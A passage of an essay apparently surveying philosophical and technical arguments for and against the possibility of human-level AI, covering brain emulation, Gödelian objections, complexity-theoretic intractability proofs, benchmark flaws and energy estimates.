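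Chalmers has two arguments that bear on this, because each describes a way to make AI without first understanding intelligence. The main one is his emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

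He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of other organs do. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Premise (3) is close to true by definition if we judge intelligence by behaviour, so the argument depends mostly on (2).

Chalmers gives two reasons for (2). The first is that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any degree of accuracy. This is the computability premise again, and it shows only that emulation is possible in principle. The second is that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. Only the second reason bears on whether people will ever emulate a brain.

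Copying a brain should be easier than designing one, because the copier only has to measure a single design that is known to work. One participant in the thread compared reverse-engineering the brain to a vast search, since the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the brain's complexity. Another thought this was a mistake, and compared the task to already having a machine that finds needles in haystacks, being able to see its loops of copper wire and its plug, and only needing to build another one.

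The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised a similar worry, arguing that designing a system more intelligent than humans would take complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that people could then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation.

Copying a brain could still fail if the copy left out something important. Participants in the thread recalled an experiment in which artificial evolution produced a circuit that could tell sounds apart. Some of its transistors seemed only to drain power, but the circuit did not work without them, and the design did not work on other transistors. If brains depended on quirks like these, a simplified copy would be useless.

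But organisms do not seem so delicate. As one participant observed, nature can mix the genetic "programs" of different individuals at random and the result still works. A brain that depended on every quirk of its parts would not survive this mixing. This is good evidence that an emulation could leave out a lot of detail, though it doesn't establish how much.

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that he expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and across the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science. He also assumed that research continues and that people can afford the result.

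The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops them. Chalmers reasons that evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He adds that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so a critic who rejects that premise must think that evolution needed supernatural help, a nonmechanical process or an extraordinary amount of luck.

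Evolution produced human brains without having a brain itself, so a process can produce something more complex than itself. This answers the suggestion that intelligence can evolve but cannot be made. People can use selection without understanding what it produces, as farmers did when they improved their crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But the process must work in the time available, and natural evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

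Plotnitsky doubted that people could reproduce the complexity of evolution's long history. Chalmers replied that they would need only to run a process like it in the relevant respects, not repeat it. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that they could do so within centuries. Partly for this reason, and partly because evolution may have been very lucky, he relied mainly on emulation and treated the evolutionary argument as secondary.

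Deutsch found a different reason for optimism in biology. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he argued that since humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the information needed to achieve it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He inferred that the answer cannot be very difficult, and thought that only a single idea might be missing. But those differences act on an ape's brain that already works, so someone who starts without one also has to supply everything it contributes.

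### A ceiling at the human level

An emulation would not by itself take people beyond human intelligence because, as Chalmers notes, improving an emulation past a certain point does not make it more intelligent. But defenders often argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had the highest possible level of intelligence.

One participant in the LessWrong thread read Yudkowsky's joke as an argument about the maximum possible level of intelligence. If strong AI is impossible, that maximum must be too low for it. But there is no obvious reason for the maximum to be just above the human level, so it is almost certainly either far above us or below us. It can't be below us, because we exist. It must therefore be far above us, which means strong AI is possible.

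How unlikely it is that the ceiling on intelligence lies just above the human level depends on how one measures intelligence and how high the ceiling could be. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is somewhere between the human level and 100 times that level. If every point in that range is equally likely, the chance that the ceiling is within 10 per cent of the human level is 0.1/99, or about 0.1 per cent. If it is equally likely to fall within any doubling, the chance is log 1.1/log 100, or about 2 per cent. If the range goes up only to twice the human level, the two figures become 10 per cent and 14 per cent. Nobody knows which range or scale is right, so the argument gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling is just above us but doesn't establish how unlikely that is.

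The calculation also assumes that the ceiling and the human level are unrelated. They would be connected if evolution had kept increasing intelligence until it could go no further. One participant replied that a species would either reach the ceiling before it created a civilisation or create one while still far below the ceiling. Our ancestors went a very long time without creating one, which suggests that humans are not far above the minimum that civilisation requires. Even McDermott, who sees little reason to think that machines could go far beyond us, agrees that it would be surprising if that minimum were also the maximum.

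Engineers can also ignore some of the constraints on evolution, such as our ancestors' need to find enough food to keep their brains running. Another participant compared intelligence with speed. Evolution took many millions of years to produce horses and birds, but engineers built vehicles many times faster within decades. The participant acknowledged that this was "absolutely not an existence proof", and intelligence may not be like speed.

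A critic could say that the human brain is at a local peak, where any small change makes it worse. Much better designs might exist, but they would be very different, and people might not be intelligent enough to find them. The reply in the thread was that evolution selected brains for surviving as hunter-gatherers, and a peak for that purpose need not be a peak for designing algorithms, which our ancestors did not have to do. Chalmers adds that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so at least one small change is more likely to be an improvement. And a designer who sees a promising but very different design can go straight to it, without a series of small improvements.

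Defenders of this argument can accept that machine intelligence has a limit. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with replies, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who compares intelligent machines with a computer that designs faster computers. Such a computer might speed up progress for a while, he says, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. The collection's reply is that the physical limits still allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. The reply includes no calculation, but Hawkins also gives no reason to place the limits near the human level. His comparison suggests they are well above it, since computers already do arithmetic far faster than people.

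Participants in the LessWrong thread suggested several reasons why a ceiling on intelligence might be near the human level without any coincidence. Thinking systems might become unreliable once they are complex enough, and some mental illness might be an early sign of this. We might be living in a simulation whose makers limit how intelligent anything can become. Or perhaps every strong AI immediately kills everyone, so the only people still alive are in worlds where AI cannot work. Any of these would defeat the claim that a ceiling just above us is improbable, but nobody offered evidence for any of them.

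The argument from coincidence also does not rule out a limit that depends on the designer. If nothing could design anything more intelligent than itself, every species would be limited to its own level, and it would be no coincidence that humans could not get past the human level. But evolution is a counterexample to any general rule of this kind, and chess programs that beat the people who wrote them are a narrow one.

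Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. Suppose that each generation of machines designs the next, and that the gains in intelligence are 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. The machines would keep improving but stay close to the human level, never becoming more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who designed the first generation.

Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious obstacle concerning the structure of intelligence. He expects the gains to grow instead, because small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. He suggests that Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is some evidence about differences between people, but it does not settle what happens far above the human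 level. In his reply to critics, Chalmers wrote that his arguments may depend largely on this issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

Even if machines could never be much more intelligent than people, they might be much faster. Chalmers asks readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so a few hundred machines as able as those scientists could do this if each worked 160 million times as fast. Perhaps no hardware could run a mind at that speed, but that would be a separate limit from one on intelligence.

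## Arguments that no machine can match human intelligence

People who accept that brains are physical can still deny that a computer will ever match one. Lucas and Penrose argue that no program could do what human mathematicians do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical model that a program for the mind would need. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that a suitable program exists but argue that nobody could find it by training a machine on human behaviour, because the search would take too long.

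### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, stated so exactly that a computer could check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers, a result known as his first incompleteness theorem.

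Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement G that is true exactly if F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

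Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. A computer with a fixed program can prove only the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove F's Gödel statement, G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
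4. So no computer with a fixed program can do everything a human mathematician can do.

Lucas thought of his argument as a contest. An opponent describes a machine supposedly equivalent to Lucas's mind, and Lucas replies with that machine's Gödel sentence. The opponent can improve the machine, but Lucas then finds the Gödel sentence for the new version.

Most critics accept premise (1), and premise (2) is Gödel's theorem, so they attack (3). Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows a consistent F cannot prove about itself. Mathematicians are often confident that some simple system is consistent, but Lucas needs to know this about the system that would generate everything he could ever prove. He would therefore have to know that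 his own mathematical reasoning will never lead him into a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960, and it is still the standard one.

Nobody has much basis for that kind of confidence. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, tried to derive arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

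Lucas answered that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a program could also withdraw a statement when it found a conflict. And even if Lucas is consistent, he may be unable to prove it, in which case he is in the same position as a consistent machine.

Penrose tried to strengthen the argument by considering the methods that mathematicians as a whole regard as beyond doubt. If they knew that these methods were sound, and that a formal system F captured them, they could see that a statement F could not prove was true. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that mathematicians can know they are sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not they are machines. In a simplified example, Ann, who could be a human or a computer, is certain that everything she believes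 is true. She reads the sentence "Ann will never believe this sentence." She reasons that if she believed it, it would be false, and since she has no false beliefs, she will never believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she now believes it, and it is false.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley had used a similar sentence against Lucas in 1962, one stating that Lucas could not consistently assert it. Other people can consistently assert that sentence, but that doesn't show that they have better minds than Lucas or that they are not machines.

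Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or people can never solve certain mathematical problems. Lucas and Penrose would need to rule out the second possibility, but their argument gives no independent reason to do so.

If Penrose's argument were sound, it would show that matching human intelligence is impossible in principle, but only for digital computers. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) classes it as a claim that human thinking is uncomputable. He notes that Penrose allows thinking to be computation in some broader sense than a Turing machine's. A machine that used the same physics as the brain would therefore be possible, as Chalmers pointed out.

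Even if the argument were sound, the gap between people and computers would also be narrow. A computer would only be unable to recognise the truth of certain statements connected with its own consistency, and very little of what people fear from AI depends on that ability. A computer that could not see the truth of its own G could still design a pathogen or empty a bank account, so the argument would give almost no support to the objection to safety work.

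### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith have a much broader target. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general ability of a crow. They think Dreyfus was right that human thought does not follow logical rules, but they rest their case on the mathematics of complex systems rather than on his philosophy. The foreword to their book gives a simplified version of the argument, which comes to this:

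1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
3. To write that software, people would need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

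Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system, in their sense, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and its parts affect one another in ways that depend on the context. It can also evolve, so there is no fixed list of the states it might be in. All living things are complex in this sense, and so is a turbulent stream of water. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is only complicated, and engineers can write down equations for most of what it does.

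Most critics attack (4), (2) or both. Landgrebe and Smith defend (4) most precisely in their October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, using the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories, so one long record is enough to show how the process typically behaves. If a process is not ergodic, a record of its past may be a poor guide to its typical behaviour.

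Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical player has about 52p. A tiny number of very lucky players account for the difference.

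Machine learning depends on a similar relation between past and future. To train a program f, engineers adjust it until it makes small errors on a set of n examples. They measure the average error as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how bad the difference is. A low average guarantees good performance later only if there are enough examples and the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are not ergodic, so the later cases never do. However well a program does on past conversations, there is no guarantee for the next one.

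This defence has two weaknesses. First, a lack of ergodicity does not by itself make modelling impossible. Peters's gamble is not ergodic, but a little arithmetic is enough to work out what happens to the average player and the typical one. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not as simple as this. Second, the obstacle would then have to be that complex systems have no stable rules for a model to capture, and the essay does not prove that.

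The other weakness is that the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People also learn from the past with no guarantee that it will prepare them for the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If so, at least one physical system can do this, and they need to explain why no program could.

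#### Their answers to physics and to neural network theory

Defenders of AI often reply that the brain is a finite physical system, so by Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics does not support it because physicists' models are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or highly idealised settings. Their main answer is that nobody can get the equations and starting conditions for a brain. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and could not be used to predict an open environment.

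This last point sets too high a standard for intelligence. A doctor who meets a patient with an unfamiliar disease cannot predict the environment either, but she can examine the patient, try a treatment and change her mind. An exact simulation of her brain, given the same sights and sounds, would do as well, so a standard that excludes the simulation would also exclude her.

The point about equations and starting conditions is much stronger, but it would make AGI infeasible rather than impossible. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine in their book, but this point doesn't show that AGI is impossible in that way.

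Landgrebe and Smith give a similar answer to people who appeal to the universal approximation theorems for neural networks. These theorems show that a fairly simple network, if it is large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and conclude that networks' ability to represent intelligent behaviour is not the bottleneck. But they object that the theorems do not show that training on finite data would find the right network. The theorems also apply to a fixed function, whereas the right response to the world keeps changing.

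They are right that the theorems do not prove AI possible, but their reply leaves them with a claim about what machines can learn. Guerzhoy found that a surprisingly large number of doubts about language models also turn into claims of this kind. He gives the example of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom he interprets as arguing that human-level language needs a model of the world, which language models lack. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the doubt is about whether it could learn one from text. That question is partly empirical, and test results should bear on it.

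#### Their answer to benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith do not trust the test results. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

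SWE-bench Pro's makers tried to avoid this by using code that was not publicly available. Leading models solved about 23 per cent of its problems when it came out, whereas comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap arose partly because the new problems were longer and harder.

Their other examples come from different kinds of test:

- In multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from them, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the questions before.
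- When developers use one model to grade another, the grader tends to favour longer answers and is swayed by citations and formatting.
- On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

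The criticisms are fair, but the flaws can bias scores in either direction. Prior exposure to the answers makes a model's score too high, but some of the flawed tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions, which makes a score too low. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that bad benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis, since a faulty test cannot show that an ability is missing.

In an essay dated 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith say they expect that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held out of training, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from that training. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science, with a proof that nobody had written before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematical proof has strict rules and is not a complex environment. That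 reply would be consistent with their theory, but they would have to narrow their prediction considerably.

#### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) responds to the book. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, and Landgrebe and Smith thank him in their acknowledgements. He first questions the word "cannot" in (4), which could mean that no mathematics now known can model a complex system, or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the weaker claim, while their conclusion needs the stronger one. In several places they write of "existing" or "known" kinds of mathematics, which leaves room for others.

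Landgrebe and Smith say that the impossibility they claim is mathematical, like that of solving the halting problem. Rapaport points out that they have no proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that any supposed solution leads to a contradiction. They argue instead that the necessary advance must be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

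Rapaport also finds an omission in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which states that there are three types of logic that a Turing machine can handle. He names three more, one of which researchers at Buffalo had used in AI for about forty years. He suggests that if Landgrebe and Smith overlooked possibilities in such a simple case, they may have overlooked some in harder ones.

Rapaport also objects to the demand for an accurate model in (2) and (3). He distinguishes between simulating a person, which means producing the same behaviour by any method, and emulating one, which means going through the same steps. AI researchers mostly need only to simulate. They do not have to match any particular person, since human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

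Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine with an inadequate model of conversation might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun. People do both, and Rapaport adds that a machine that missed puns might still "rule the world", which is the possibility that matters for safety work.

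He thinks an incomplete model may even be an advantage. In an example he borrows from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist would gain nothing from a description of every atom of gas in the balloon and would probably find it distracting. People also have to act on rough, partial ideas of the world, because nobody could take in everything.

Rapaport's reply about imperfect models is stronger than his reply about new mathematics, which might never come. Landgrebe and Smith note that hopes of a full mathematical understanding of turbulence, which they consider one of the simplest complex systems, rose in 1941 and later faded. That is some evidence that brilliant people cannot produce the necessary mathematics on demand, so Rapaport is too harsh when he says that Landgrebe and Smith offer only pessimism. But engineers have designed aircraft that fly safely through turbulence by using approximate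 models, wind tunnels and generous safety margins. If approximate models are also enough for intelligence, building AI would not require new mathematics.

No one, including Rapaport, has shown that approximate models are enough to do everything people can do, but a machine could be dangerous without doing all of it.

### The theorem about learning from human behaviour

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for human-like behaviour exists. But they dispute the claim, common among AI companies, that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI, and soon. They argue that producing AGI through machine learning is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that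 superficially resembles a human mind.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and something b that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that responds to situations in a human-like way.

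The theorem sets a very low standard for success. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. A program that chose at random would succeed with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a small margin. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and she needs to do only slightly better. She does not have to succeed at every attempt either. It is enough if her method works with a small probability δ(n). The only condition on ε and δ is that they must not shrink too fast. As n grows, each must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

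Van Rooij and her colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their theorem is that no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

#### The proof and its assumption

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of 0s and 1s and y is a single 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program can predict y noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which is true.

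Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, run her method on some of the pairs, and test the resulting program on fresh ones. She would repeat this enough times and pick the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, there probably isn't one. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

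In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) had proved that learning short programs in this way is NP-hard, a result the theorem depends on. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if computers could solve one in polynomial time, they could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

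Nobody has proved that this can't happen, so the theorem depends on an assumption. The assumption has to cover methods that use chance, because Ingenia's procedure uses random samples and may occasionally give the wrong answer, and Hirahara's proof also uses randomness. It is written NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and make errors with a small probability. It implies the better-known assumption that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without tossing coins. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, but neither has been proved.

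The theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time to solve. It therefore still holds even though that hypothesis has been refuted, with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). But the theorem's practical meaning is less clear than van Rooij and her colleagues suggest. They say that the resources needed for situations of realistic complexity would be "astronomical", but their assumption guarantees only that the worst-case time eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

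Both 2^√n and 2ⁿ grow faster than any polynomial in n. When n is 400, 2^√n is about a million steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹²⁰, which no computer could ever do. When n is 10,000, even 2^√n is about 10³⁰. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many hard problems take close to exponential time, and those arguments have now lost their support. Learning human behaviour could still be hopelessly slow, but the theorem does not show how large a situation has to be before that happens.

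#### Guerzhoy's objection

Critics attack the step from the formal problem to human behaviour. In the proof, Ingenia's method has to work on any distribution of examples that a computer could generate efficiently. But human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it is highly structured. Guerzhoy (2024) gives chess as an example in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Human players' moves follow the rules of the game, so a learner can exclude most distributions from the start.

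Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", the mathematics does not change, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs. But machines learned to do this more than a decade ago. The proof would also imply that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below a given level.

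Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that some distributions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of them. It is a mistake to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. For example, SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP. But it is easy if every condition involves at most two of the values, so showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list.

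They describe their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in those ways but may have made it harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. If her task is harder than the real one, a lower bound on its difficulty does not apply to the real task.

The low standard counts against van Rooij and her colleagues. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible method could produce a program that was noticeably better than chance. A program that replied at random would almost never give a sensible answer, because almost all strings of letters are gibberish, and any chatbot does far better than that. They reply that a program can do well in simple situations and still be wrong in exponentially many others, and that anyone who finds an AI very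 human-like has not tested it critically enough. But ordinary conversation is not a trivially simple situation, and it is the sort of human behaviour that the theorem is supposed to cover.

#### Attempts to repair the proof

One could defend the theorem by arguing that human behaviour includes every kind of difficulty, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people often behave like this. When they do, they usually write down the intermediate steps or follow a method already published as a computer program, and a learner could use those steps or that program.

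People do some things that no machine could learn to predict. One of Guerzhoy's examples is a person who enciphers messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random characters that the sender uses only once. Without the pad, the enciphered message looks like random noise. But another person could not predict it either, so the failure is not evidence about the machine's intelligence. To repair the proof, someone would have to find human behaviour that is both impossible to learn and important for intelligence.

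A proof that no machine can match human intelligence would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No learner does well on every possible distribution, but one with the right bias can do very well on a particular kind. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. People may never find a bias that suits human behaviour as a whole, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of this. He adds that he has not proved the opposite either, and that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

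In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises a further difficulty for physicalists who think that no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible time. Physical processes on Earth have already produced such language, so either P = NP and the task was tractable after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke.

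An easier way out is to give up the claim that the task is intractable. Van Rooij and her colleagues can also reply that evolution never had to solve Ingenia's problem, which is to find a program that matches a record of human behaviour. Evolution produced organisms that survived, and human behaviour is whatever some of those organisms happened to do.

That reply defends the theorem but shows how little it could rule out. Even if the proof could be repaired, it would establish only that imitating people from examples of their behaviour is infeasible. It would not apply to someone who scanned a brain, because a scan contains information that behaviour alone does not. Nor would it apply to a machine that learned by trial and error to achieve goals in the world without imitating people. Such a machine could be very good at achieving its goals even if it failed every test of human-likeness.

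## Arguments that AI is possible in principle but out of reach

A physicalist can agree that brains prove matter can be intelligent and still expect that nobody will ever build AI. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland is physically possible, but no government is planning one. AI might be similarly infeasible because it would take too much computing power and energy, or because evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. People may also lack the intelligence to design it, or may stop trying before they succeed.

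### Computing power and energy

How much computing a brain does depends on how much of its detail matters. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives the computing needed to simulate one neuron in real time, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and one with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. The table multiplies such figures by the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. Its last column shows the power that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, would need to run each simulation at its usual efficiency of about 80 billion FLOPS per watt.

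| Level of detail | FLOPS for a whole brain | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 1 to 12 W |
| Very simple neurons | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 kW |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 10¹⁷ | 1.5 MW |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 1.5 to 15 GW |

A human brain runs on about 12 watts. Estimates of what a machine would need to match it differ by a factor of ten billion, and nobody knows which is right. The machine would use less power than a kettle if very simple model neurons are enough, but it would need at least one large power station if every compartment of each neuron matters.

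Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, start from an even higher figure. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, but they argue that present kinds of chip would need far too much energy for it. Their equation is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the brain's 12 watts and f is the number of times more power a computer needs to do the same computation, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, which they take to be all 8 billion. The last factor, s, is the margin by which it has to outdo them. They set this at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

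The machine would need 7.78 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If it had to outdo only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of f comes from a single project, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which used about 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons of mouse cortex in fine biological detail. Scaled up to a human brain, that is 2.7 GW. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply by another 30,000. They miscalculate 2.7 GW divided by 12 W as 9 × 10⁸, when it is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting this cuts both answers to a quarter, but the lower one is still about 200 times American capacity.

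The assumption behind f is a bigger problem. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, but they insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But estimating an AI's power consumption from Blue Brain's is like estimating a car's fuel consumption from the electricity needed to simulate an ox.

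They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem. They are right about a machine that has to outdo 8 billion people, but if it only has to outdo one person, the saving reduces their figure to 970 GW, which is below American generating capacity. Correcting the slip reduces it further, to about 240 GW. Such a machine would be absurdly expensive, but these figures contradict their claim that, under any reasonable assumptions, the total is orders of magnitude beyond that of a large industrial country.

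It is also unclear why a machine would have to outdo everyone at once. A phone can beat every living chess player while using less power than their brains combined. Stiefel and Coggan reply that chess is a formal game, very different from dealing with the real world. That is true, but a machine could do great harm without surpassing all of humanity at everything.

Present-day AI is a better guide to the resources that useful abilities require. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build. Meeting Stiefel and Coggan's lower figure would take nearly a million of these data centres. Yet Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that existing computers could run about 7 million digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

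In *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, an online discussion of the best arguments against worrying about AI, one participant argued that no circuit similar to the brain could use much less power than the brain does. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, and sending a signal a millimetre or so takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, for a total of 10 watts. Another replied that neurons use millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information. The first participant answered that the limit ignores the energy needed to move signals along wires.

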